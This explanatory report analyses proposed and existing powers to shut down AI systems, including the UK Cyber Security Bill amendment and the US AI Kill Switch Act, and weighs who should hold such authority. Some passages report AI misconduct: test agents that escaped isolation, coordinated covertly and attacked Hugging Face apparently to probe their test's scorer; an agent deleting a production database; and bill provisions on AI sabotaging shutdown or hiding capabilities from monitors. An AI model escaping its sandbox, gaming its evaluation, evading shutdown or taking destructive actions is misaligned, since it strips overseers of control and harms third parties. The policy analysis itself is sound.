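Britain had no AI statute in July 2026, but MPs from several parties wanted to add a shutdown power to a cyber security bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward their proposal, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which would have let ministers shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, if an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and this posed a catastrophic risk.

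The amendment covered several practical problems that most shutdown laws don't cover. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, rehearse shutdowns and follow a set process before restarting. Ministers would have had to explain each order to Parliament within seven days. If ministers had closed a site themselves because its operator wasn't complying, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

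The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). The government reasoned that a block inside Britain would achieve little if the same models remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). By October the bill had moved to the House of Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers, calling them a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

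This argument is good if the danger is a rogue AI attacking Britain from servers abroad. It is much weaker against strikers who want AI out of their own workplaces and schools, because a block would cut most people off from the popular chatbots even if a determined minority got around it.

The government has since concentrated on preparing for incidents. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A week later the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Critics already think the amendment goes too far. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion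 to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

UK ministers might be able to order a shutdown in a severe emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. Those regulations lapse within 30 days and can't ban a strike.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down AI systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

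The bill would cover only large systems and large companies. Developing the system must have required computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must offer the system to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would have to update these definitions every year, so the bill's coverage could grow or shrink without another vote in Congress.

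The Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The text before the US House of Representatives lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
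- people lose control of the system, for example because it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "structured testing". Otherwise, the Secretary could order any step the company must be able to take, from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to warn its users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, and officials would check that it had.

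A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the shutdown would continue in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill doesn't say how long an order could last or what a company must prove to end it. By contrast, when US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, they later specified the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

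A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual AI revenue would lose a year's worth in 25 days. A much larger company might find it cheaper to pay. If ChatGPT's 100 million subscriptions brought in $20 each per month, OpenAI would collect about $2 billion a month and pay up to about $600 million in fines. But the government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and executives who defied the court would risk punishment for contempt.

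The bill is a long way from becoming law. In early October it was in a House subcommittee and Moran was its only cosponsor, according to Perez. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by the end of the current session on 3 January 2027, though the sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### If millions demanded a shutdown

In the running example, 33 of every 100 adults have stopped using AI and are demanding that the government switch it off. If the AI Kill Switch Act were in force, the Secretary couldn't order a shutdown because of the strike alone, however many people had joined. Public opinion isn't a covered incident, and neither is mass unemployment caused by systems that work as their developers intended.

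A Secretary who wanted to satisfy the strikers might look for an incident that technically qualifies. The bill requires deaths or financial damage for only one of its four kinds of incident, so an agent ignoring an instruction in an important setting might be enough. But the order would have to be proportionate, and it would be hard to justify shutting down a whole model over a minor fault. The order could also apply only to the company involved, so the Secretary would need an incident at each company to switch off every large model.

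Congress could pass a new law instead. In 2024 it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, even though about 170 million Americans used TikTok, because it accepted the government's concern that China could collect their data. A strike could persuade Congress to pass a law against AI, but chatbot companies and their users would probably argue that it restricted speech. To defend it, the government would need a strong justification specific to AI, backed by evidence of harm.

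### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards reduced, by running about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up, and got onto the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn more about the program scoring their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez recounts.

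Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act used this incident to promote the bill. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes the bill as a response to OpenAI's disclosure. But the bill might not have covered the break-in, because the break-in began in a test. OpenAI could have argued that everything its agents did was part of "structured testing", a phrase the bill doesn't define.

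The government could reasonably reply that the bill requires red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, to take place in a controlled environment, and that agents attacking another company over the internet have clearly left one. I expect many judges would accept that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, but a company could dispute it for weeks. The draft text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the exclusion probably wasn't written with this case in mind. Adding that the exclusion ends once a test affects outsiders' systems would fix this.

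Even a clearer bill wouldn't have helped during the attack, because the Secretary has to send the order to a specific company, and for four days nobody knew that it should go to OpenAI.

### Open-weight models under the bill

Many open-weight models would fall outside the bill. A model whose developer spent $40 million on computing power would cost too little to qualify. A developer that spent $200 million but gave the weights away might not earn the required $500 million from them. It is also unclear whether offering a model for download is similar enough to offering a hosted service for the bill to apply.

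The bill could still affect other companies that run the model. A cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting a sufficiently expensive open-weight model would probably be covered, even if it hadn't developed the model. The Secretary could order that company to stop running its copies. Smaller hosts and people running a copy at home would be exempt.

### What courts can order

Courts can stop an AI system without a special AI law, but somebody has to sue. Of the 41 court-ordered stops in Perez's study, 28 involved public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, and 13 involved private claims. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition on São Paulo's metro. American judges usually grant an early injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win and likely to suffer harm that money can't repair. A mere possibility of such harm isn't enough, which is a serious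 obstacle for anyone suing over future disasters.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

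Those quotations embarrass the companies but may not win the case. Private plaintiffs who sue under California's main unfair competition law generally have to show they have already lost money or property. A judge may also think that Congress should decide whether a whole industry can continue. Even if the nonprofits won everything they asked for, people could still use today's models, because the suit is about developing new ones.

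Courts can also undo a government's shutdown. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this wasn't contempt of court. An agency that switched off every AI model because one had misbehaved would face the same objection, and would need evidence that the others were dangerous too.

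### What companies can decide for themselves

A company can withdraw its own model without anyone's permission, although it may owe customers refunds or compensation. Agreeing with competitors to do the same is legally riskier. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

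The subscribers will need to prove that the companies made an agreement. US antitrust law doesn't forbid competitors from making similar decisions separately, and several executives endorsing the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken the antitrust risk seriously enough to ask the government for a narrow exemption covering safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

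A strike's organisers would want all the companies to stop together, but if four rivals jointly promised to withdraw their chatbots, customers could sue them. Each company could stop alone without that risk, but it would lose business to the others. A government order to all four would solve both problems, which may be why some executives prefer regulation.

The biggest developers' safety policies contain no promise to switch off a running model. According to Perez's survey, the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI deal with delaying development or withholding a release. In August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's highest category of hacking ability. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, but continued developing the model. Anthropic revealed the same month that it had undone part of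 a model's training in February and frozen some of its training environments in April. It had told nobody outside the company at the time.

Anthropic's latest delay was public from the start. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI. Amodei said no incident had prompted this.

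The decision shows that a company can slow down without being forced to by a law, a court or a strike, but one company may achieve little by doing so. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

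## Who should hold that authority

A company that pauses its own AI can restart it at any time, so some people would rather leave such decisions to governments. But governments have often misused similar powers. The law can determine who may switch AI off, but who ought to do so depends on legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept a decision even when it goes against them. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

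### Seven possible decision-makers

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and a well-designed law could improve several of them.

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge of the system | Incentive to stop it | Answers to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes to a day | The best | Weak, because stopping loses customers | Its owners | It leaves a harmful system running |
| Cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Often poor | Weak, unless it fears being sued | Its owners | It cuts off a customer that competes with it |
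| Executive agency | Hours to days | Mostly second-hand | Strong after a disaster, weaker before | Ministers, courts and voters | Officials punish critics or extract favours |
| Court | Hours to years | Whatever the parties present | None until somebody sues | Higher courts | It acts too late |
| Legislature | Days to years | Second-hand, from hearings | Depends on voters and lobbyists | Voters | It passes a sweeping law in a panic |
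| Referendum | Months to years | Uneven | Strong if many people feel harmed | Nobody | A majority removes something a minority needs |
| International body | Months to years | Whatever members share | Weak while members compete | Member governments | Powerful members exempt themselves |

The developer can act fastest and knows the system best, but it may lose customers to rivals if it shuts the system down. Vermeer, the RAND researcher, told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one would be trivial. An agency has less to lose from a shutdown, but Perez points out that outsiders depend heavily on the developer's own tests. An official with full legal power could therefore be relying on evidence the developer selected.

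No candidate does well in every column, which is a good reason to divide the power between agencies. But several agencies would find it harder to coordinate than one, and according to Perez, even a single authority would struggle to contact everyone who controls part of an AI system, put their actions in the right order and check that each had worked.

Dividing authority by how long the shutdown would last would probably work better. A company could stop its own system immediately, and an agency could order a shutdown of a few days. A court would have to approve anything longer, and only the legislature could withdraw AI from the whole country for months.

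### Emergency power or power grab

The debate over the AI Kill Switch Act is mostly about the second of those steps, the agency's emergency order. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows why an agency needs a proper power. The trade law behind the withdrawal let officials either do nothing or force a shutdown with worldwide effects, he writes, while his bill would let them restrict a system before shutting it down. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the government must be able to shut AI systems down when they threaten national security.

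Lieu compares this power to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison works well for one faulty model, because the regulator can point to a defect and customers can switch to another, but it works poorly for a shutdown of every chatbot, which would remove the alternatives too.

The bill allows shutdown orders only after specified kinds of incident, so the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) overstates it by warning that the government could shut AI down "on a whim". But the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether such an incident had occurred, and an order would have no end date. A Secretary who wanted a favour from an AI company might get it just by privately threatening an order, which would leave a court nothing to review.

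Another objection is that the switch would be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its human controllers. A switch that relied on those passwords would not work. More worryingly, an attacker could use the switch to turn off AI that hospitals or power companies need. Perez wants every stop command to carry proof of who sent it and the stopping mechanism kept out of the agent's reach. These precautions would help, but an attacker could still steal an official's credentials, so many separate switches are probably safer than one that reaches everything.

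Feldgoise and colleagues link to several recent proposals besides Lieu's bill, including an order that California's governor issued in September. If both a state and the federal government could stop the same model, a company might receive conflicting orders about when to restart it.

### What governments have done with internet shutdowns

Governments already have practice at switching off a technology that people depend on, the internet. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. They work with Access Now, which campaigns against shutdowns. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists 96 in 14 countries from January 2025 to January 2026. Access Now also counts blocks on single apps, which may explain part of the difference.

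Armed conflict was the most common setting, with 125 shutdowns. Another 64 took place during protests or political instability, 12 around elections and 11 during school exams, to prevent cheating. Iraq alone cut off the whole country 36 times for exams between May and September. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has warned that governments increasingly cut access during protests, elections and crises, according to UN Geneva (2026).

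Officials often gave no reason. Outside India, where the law requires them to publish shutdown orders, they publicly acknowledged only 33% of the protest-related shutdowns. When they gave a reason, they cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. In Togo, after protests against a new constitution, the authorities slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months.

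This record applies only partly to AI. Many of these governments face weaker courts and newspapers than the US and British governments do, and losing a chatbot does less harm than losing all contact with other people. But India is a democracy and had 65 shutdowns in 2025, and The Wire lists Lithuania and the United States among seven countries that had their first recorded shutdown that year. People also ask chatbots about politics, so a government could be tempted to switch one off before an election because of the answers it gives voters.

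India's experience suggests that publishing orders does little to prevent internet shutdowns. An automatic end date might do more, since 75 of the shutdowns in 2025 continued into 2026. Court review helps only if it is quick. A West African regional court ruled in 2025 that Senegal's shutdown was unlawful, nearly two years after it had ended.

### Failing to stop and stopping wrongly

Anyone with the power to stop a system can fail to use it in an emergency or use it needlessly. Perez illustrates both mistakes with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button for no reason can injure riders, because the escalator stops suddenly.

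Perez's incident study mainly documents failures to stop when stopping was warranted, while most of the internet shutdowns should not have happened. A rule that makes one of these mistakes rarer usually makes the other more common, so the choice of rule depends on how much harm each mistake does.

Let p be the chance that a system is dangerous, H the harm a dangerous system would do, and C the cost of stopping it. If stopping the system would prevent all the harm, it is worthwhile on average when p × H > C. The table applies this test to a shutdown of all generative AI in the United States, taking C from the earlier upper estimates of lost working time, which were $1.4 billion for one working day and $29.5 billion for a month.

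| Harm if the danger is real | Chance of danger that justifies a one-day stop | Chance that justifies a month |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 14% | None |
| $100 billion | 1.4% | 30% |
| $1 trillion | 0.14% | 3% |

These figures leave out patients who would suffer during the shutdown, and nobody in an emergency would know p or H precisely. But the figures still show why time limits matter. Officials can reasonably order a one-day stop on weak evidence, then use the day to find out more. They should need much better evidence to extend it to a month. C is far lower for a single model that users can easily replace, so officials could act sooner.

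When nobody knows whether an AI system is dangerous, what happens to it depends on who bears the burden of proof. At present, that is usually whoever wants to stop the system. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty about whether AI could cause human extinction. They base a legal duty to reduce that risk on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty doesn't justify delay when the harm could be irreversible.

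In the formula, extinction makes H so large that almost any p would justify a stop. This weakens the argument, because people can imagine a tiny chance of disaster from nearly anything, including a shutdown. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle requires. The principle gives governments a good reason to have the power to stop AI, but much less guidance about when to use it.

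Officials would hesitate to order a stop if the government had to pay compensation for every mistaken one, but they would have less reason to be careful if it never paid. Germany's parliament voted for an early end to nuclear power in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, and ten years later the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. A government can afford that sum when parliament has had time to consider the decision, but the prospect of such a bill could frighten an official who has an hour to decide.

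One compromise is to let companies sue for damages only if an order was unreasonable on the evidence available at the time. Mark Nitzberg told Hall that people might have to act before they had all the information, so judging them by what emerged later would be unfair. Customers should get refunds whether or not the order was reasonable, because they didn't build the system or order the stop.

### Perez's plan for stopping AI agents

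Perez's own proposals start from the fact that no single company can fully stop an AI agent. The agent's program often runs on one company's servers and calls a model on another's, and it acts through tools that belong to others. If the model stops responding, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the agent loses access to one tool, it may try another.

Perez would therefore require whoever controls each part to keep it stoppable and to stop it when ordered. The parts include the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the servers, the chips and the power supply. Everyone involved would have to agree on a plan before the agent went into use. Voluntary cooperation has worked in the past, but it is fragile. When antivirus companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which appeared in 2008, one participant said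 the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

In an emergency, the agency in charge could also give orders to the companies that supply computing power, host models or carry agents' requests. It could act to prevent serious and imminent harm, whereas Lieu's bill requires an incident to have happened first. Each order would have to:

- name the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users;
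- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary;
- say what must happen before the system restarts, and who can certify that it has happened.

The people affected could also get a prompt review.

Such an order might have helped during the attack on Hugging Face, because officials could have sent it to a host carrying the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. It is also the part of the plan most open to abuse. Cloud companies host newspapers and opposition parties as well as AI agents, so an official who interpreted "agentic activity" too broadly would have something close to the power to shut down the internet. The main protection against this is the requirement that each order name a specific activity, which courts would have to enforce strictly.

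Officials also need evidence that doesn't come only from the developer. Hospitals and banks often see an AI system fail before its developer does, but they generally can't inspect the model. Perez proposes giving them the developer's testing records. They would report serious incidents to the regulator and the developer at the same time, whereas EU law requires them to tell the developer first. If they provided good evidence, the regulator would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Perez would also give outside evaluators a legal right to inspect models and challenge the developer's findings. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish, but their access would depend on contracts with the companies.

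The last part of the plan assumes that some stops will fail. Machines controlled by an agent would have a manual stop that anyone nearby could use. Hospitals, banks and water companies would need to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, and the regulator would need to be able to work without the systems it might switch off.

Perez would also delay some actions that can't be undone. Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. No official could have ordered a stop in time, but a rule that kept deleted files recoverable for a few days would have made the mistake much less serious. Requiring such delays is probably the cheapest of Perez's ideas, and it would be useful even if nobody ordered a shutdown.

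### Hadfield's registry

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, would rely on markets more than emergency orders. In *Building an Off Switch for AI*, Hadfield (2023) proposes a national registry for the most capable models, which she developed with Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Developers would confidentially tell the government what data and computing power they had used, along with each model's capabilities, safety test results and safeguards. The law would forbid anyone to sell, buy or give away an unregistered model or its services.

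Officials could switch off a model with a serious flaw by removing it from the registry, and businesses would then have to stop using it. Businesses would have a legal duty to check that the models they use are registered, so the government wouldn't need to inspect every office. Employers already check that new staff have permission to work, and banks check that their customers are legitimate. Investors would also be reluctant to fund a model that might lose its registration.

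A registry would work poorly in an emergency, since a deregistered model keeps running until somebody stops the servers. It is much better suited to a lasting withdrawal because it covers buyers as well as sellers and includes open-weight models, though it would do little about a copy on someone's laptop. It could also give officials considerable leverage over AI companies, especially if they could suspend a registration indefinitely. Perez notes that Hadfield's 2026 version sets no time limit on suspensions.

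### Building the capacity before the will

Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments should build the technical, institutional and legal capacity to restrict the most advanced AI development, even if they don't intend to use that capacity yet. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, he said the political will to halt this development doesn't exist but governments should have the option. He calls the capacity an "off-switch" and says it wouldn't mean shutting down all AI development.

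The best argument for this order is that political will can appear overnight, while the capacity to act on it takes years to build. After a disaster, a government without registers of data centres or trained inspectors could act only crudely or not at all. A strike could produce the same problem if a government agreed to the strikers' demand before it knew how to carry it out.

The main objection is that a later government could use the capacity to switch AI off for purposes its builders never intended. That risk is real, given how governments have used internet shutdowns. A chip that stops working without regular permission from the authorities would give a future government much more power over its opponents than trained inspectors or tested hospital fallbacks would. Governments could start with the less risky preparations and require a court's approval before anyone used the riskier ones.

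### What strikers can claim

In the running example, 33 of every 100 adults have stopped using AI, 16 still use chatbots and 51 never used them. The strikers don't need anyone's permission to refuse AI themselves, but ending everyone else's access is a much bigger claim. We found no published work on this exact question, though democracies have long had to decide what large, determined minorities may demand.

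The strength of the strikers' claim depends on which harms they want to end. Someone who thinks chatbots make people lazy can avoid most of that harm by quitting, and has a weak case for making other adults quit too. But someone who has lost a job to AI can't get it back by giving up chatbots, and someone who fears a catastrophe can't prevent it that way. They are more like waiters in a smoky restaurant, who breathe the smoke whether or not they smoke. Governments banned smoking in restaurants partly for that reason, but still let people smoke at home.

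A strike is also better evidence of strong feeling than a poll, because strikers give something up. But the 16 people still using chatbots may feel just as strongly. Some of them might be glad if everyone had to stop together, like the parents who wanted AI banned for all students. Others may need AI to read their post or do their job. The number of strikers doesn't show how many people are in each group, so it doesn't by itself entitle the strikers to a shutdown.

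It probably does entitle them to a prompt public decision. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures collected within 18 months force a national vote on changing the constitution. In the European Union, a million signatures from enough member countries only oblige the Commission to consider a proposal and reply. A third of all adults is far more than either system requires, so a government that refused even to hold a parliamentary vote would be hard to defend.

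If all 100 adults voted in a referendum, the strikers would need 18 more votes for a majority. They could win without persuading any of the remaining chatbot users if about 35% of the people who never used one joined them. In 1978, a similarly narrow majority of Austrians, 50.5% to 49.5%, voted against opening a nuclear power station that the country had already built, and it never opened. But nobody relied on that power station yet. A narrow majority is a much weaker basis for taking away something that people use every day, particularly if most of those who vote to remove it would lose nothing themselves.

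A fair shutdown would have to protect the people who voted against it. They should get notice, refunds, a copy of their data and a way to challenge the order in court. People who would suffer serious harm should get an exemption or a working substitute, because a refund wouldn't help a blind person who relies on AI to read letters. The order should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless voters or the legislature renewed it. By then, people would know what living without AI was like, and some would probably have changed their minds.

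### Orders that cross borders

Foreign users have even less say. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, people in Canada and Germany lost access because of a decision by a government they couldn't vote for. Internet shutdowns can also cross borders. Rosson and Anthonio counted 18 in 2025 that were imposed from outside the affected country or territory, and a shutdown in Cameroon disrupted the internet in the Central African Republic.

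A government that orders a worldwide stop should at least warn other governments and, if the danger allows, give foreign hospitals time to switch to a fallback. It has little reason to do so under a purely national law, because foreigners can't vote it out. Other countries could protect themselves by keeping a second supplier in a different country, though a model good enough to replace an American one might be hard to find.

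Countries without leading AI companies have the opposite problem. Their orders reach too little of the industry, as the British government argued when it rejected a kill switch. Hadfield answers that AI companies want foreign customers, so if many countries required registration, a developer would have to satisfy them or lose their markets. This could work well for a group as large as the European Union, but a small country might lose the service.

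ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* goes further and proposes an international shutdown system. A leader with evidence that a model was catastrophically dangerous would warn other leaders, who could then shut down any system trained with a similar amount of computing power. ControlAI compares this to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and suggests shutting down all advanced AI for five minutes every six months as practice. At $1.4 billion per eight-hour working day, five minutes would cost the United States about $15 million in lost time, a low price for testing the system. The real cost could be higher if some services failed to restart.

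A warning system would depend on rivals believing each other. A country behind in AI would have an obvious reason to exaggerate a danger, and the leading country would have an obvious reason to doubt it. Bourgon's institute has drafted a model international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development, with ways to verify and enforce it. Verification is the most important part because it would let governments check a claim without trusting whoever made it.

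Strikers who only want AI out of their own schools and offices don't need an international agreement. Those who fear a catastrophe would do better to demand that their government negotiate with other governments, because a national shutdown would leave much of the danger in place.

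## Whether a society that depends on AI would use its power to stop it

A government can have both the legal power and the technical means to stop an AI system and still leave it running, because too much depends on it. The argument that this will happen has four steps:

1. Essential services come to need AI.
2. Stopping AI then costs more than the danger that people can see at the time.
3. The public blames decision-makers more for a needless stop than for a late one.
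4. Decision-makers therefore wait too long.

If this is right, a society could lose its practical ability to stop AI without anyone repealing a law or removing a switch.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) focus mostly on how dependence on AI grows. They imagine AI running energy grids and holding practical knowledge that nobody has written down. In this scenario, people hand over more and more tasks until they lose the skills to take them back, and a shutdown becomes "potentially impossible". They also expect some users to defend the systems they like, much as people have kept Bitcoin and illegal websites running.

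Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts, focuses on the people who would decide whether to shut AI down. A shutdown would cause shareholders and customers clear losses, while its benefit, avoiding a disaster that might never have happened, would be spread across everyone on Earth. A correct decision may also leave no evidence that it was correct. If NASA had postponed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger because of cold weather, the crew would have lived, but no explosion would have shown that the cold was dangerous. Putting off a shutdown also looks reasonable each time, because there is always another forecast or engineering report to wait for.

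An organisation can keep its legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point but doesn't treat the outcome as inevitable. It suggests asking whether people can take a task back in practice, rather than whether they have a formal right to.

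In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but less so than the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett also warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments that wait for a clear signal may get it too late.

There is much better evidence that essential services use AI than that they need it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, quotes an expert who says AI is used throughout the oil and gas industry, including to detect leaks. But engineers found leaks before they had AI. Druzin and colleagues warn of a possible future in which shutting down AI built into power grids, communications and finance could disrupt civilisation. Losing today's chatbots and agents would probably cost the United States about 1% of its income.

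### The probability needed to act

By the test used earlier, a stop is worthwhile when the probability of disaster (p) times its harm (H) exceeds the cost of stopping (C). To justify a stop, p must therefore exceed C ÷ H. Growing dependence on AI raises C, so decision-makers need to be more certain of the danger before they act.

The table shows this for a month without generative AI in the United States, assuming the possible disaster would cost $1 trillion. The first row repeats the earlier estimate. The second uses the share of work hours that AI would save if that share kept growing at its recent pace for five more years. The last two rows use invented figures.

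| What the country would lose | Cost of a month's stop | Probability needed | Probability needed if fallbacks halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.17% of work hours | $29.5 billion | 3% | 1.5% |
| 4.7% of work hours | $64 billion | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 20% of work hours | $273 billion | 27% | 14% |
| 20% of work hours, plus $800 billion from failed services | $1.07 trillion | No probability is high enough | 54% |

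Suppose officials put the chance of disaster at 1%, and new evidence doubles their estimate every week. The estimate passes 3% after two weeks and 27% after five, so the more dependent society would wait three weeks longer. That delay matters little if the danger builds up over years, but a great deal if it spreads in days.

But dependence can also raise H, the harm from carrying on. A faulty model that helps to run power stations can do more damage than one that only drafts emails. If C, the cost of stopping, doubles along with H, the probability of harm needed to justify stopping stays the same. The argument only works if C grows faster than H, which is most likely for dangers that have little to do with how many people use AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

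The official deciding may also be weighing blame rather than harm. Let p be the probability of disaster, N the blame for a needless stop and L the blame for failing to prevent a disaster. An official who cares only about blame will stop the system when p × L > (1 − p) × N, which means when p is greater than N ÷ (N + L). If N and L are equal, the official waits until disaster is 50% likely. If N is three times L, the official waits until it is 75% likely. For the official to act at 3%, L would have to be about 32 times N.

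Officials would therefore delay for a long time even if the public blamed them equally for stopping AI needlessly and for stopping it too late. After a disaster that killed thousands, the blame might well be more than 32 times as great as for a needless stop, but officials may expect to escape it by saying that nobody could have known.

Newman's main example of decision-makers being blamed for stopping something is OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him under pressure within days. One reader replied that people turned against the board only when it became clear that the board had no good reason for the dismissal. If so, a board with strong evidence might have withstood the pressure. Newman's proposed remedy would help decision-makers do that, because it combines clear criteria with an independent official, like the range safety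 officer who decides when to destroy a failed rocket.

### Five times that people did stop

Governments and companies have stopped important technologies before, sometimes at great cost.

| What stopped | For how long | Cost | Substitutes | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian flights in the US, 2001 | About two days | Congress paid airlines $5 billion for this and later losses | Cars, trains and waiting | A visible attack, and one agency in contact with pilots |
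| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 20 months in the US | Roughly $20 billion for Boeing | Other aircraft | Two crashes, and a regulator with clear powers |
| Germany's nuclear reactors, 2011–2023 | Permanently | Probably several billion euros a year | Coal, imports and renewables | Public support and a long timetable |
| Photo recognition in Chinese chatbots, 2025 | Exam hours over a few days | Probably small | Typing the question, or waiting | A few companies, and dates known in advance |
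| Anthropic's models at the Pentagon, 2026 | Still in force in late September | No published total | OpenAI's and xAI's models | Orders from the top, and capable rivals |

In all five cases, people had a substitute or could wait. The cases therefore can't refute the dependence argument in the situation that most worries its supporters, where a society gives up an essential service for a long time and has nothing to replace it. They are more useful as evidence of how decision-makers behave when a stop is expensive but bearable.

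The closure of US airspace on 11 September 2001 shows that officials can accept major disruption within minutes. By 9:37 a.m., hijackers had flown three airliners into buildings. At 9:42, Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered all aircraft to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 did. Nobody knew how many more hijackers were in the air, but the attacks had already shown how much damage a hijacked airliner could do.

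Sliney only had pilots land sooner than planned, since every flight has to end within hours and a parked plane is safe. An AI shutdown would be different because a power grid that relies on AI has no equivalent safe state in which to stop.

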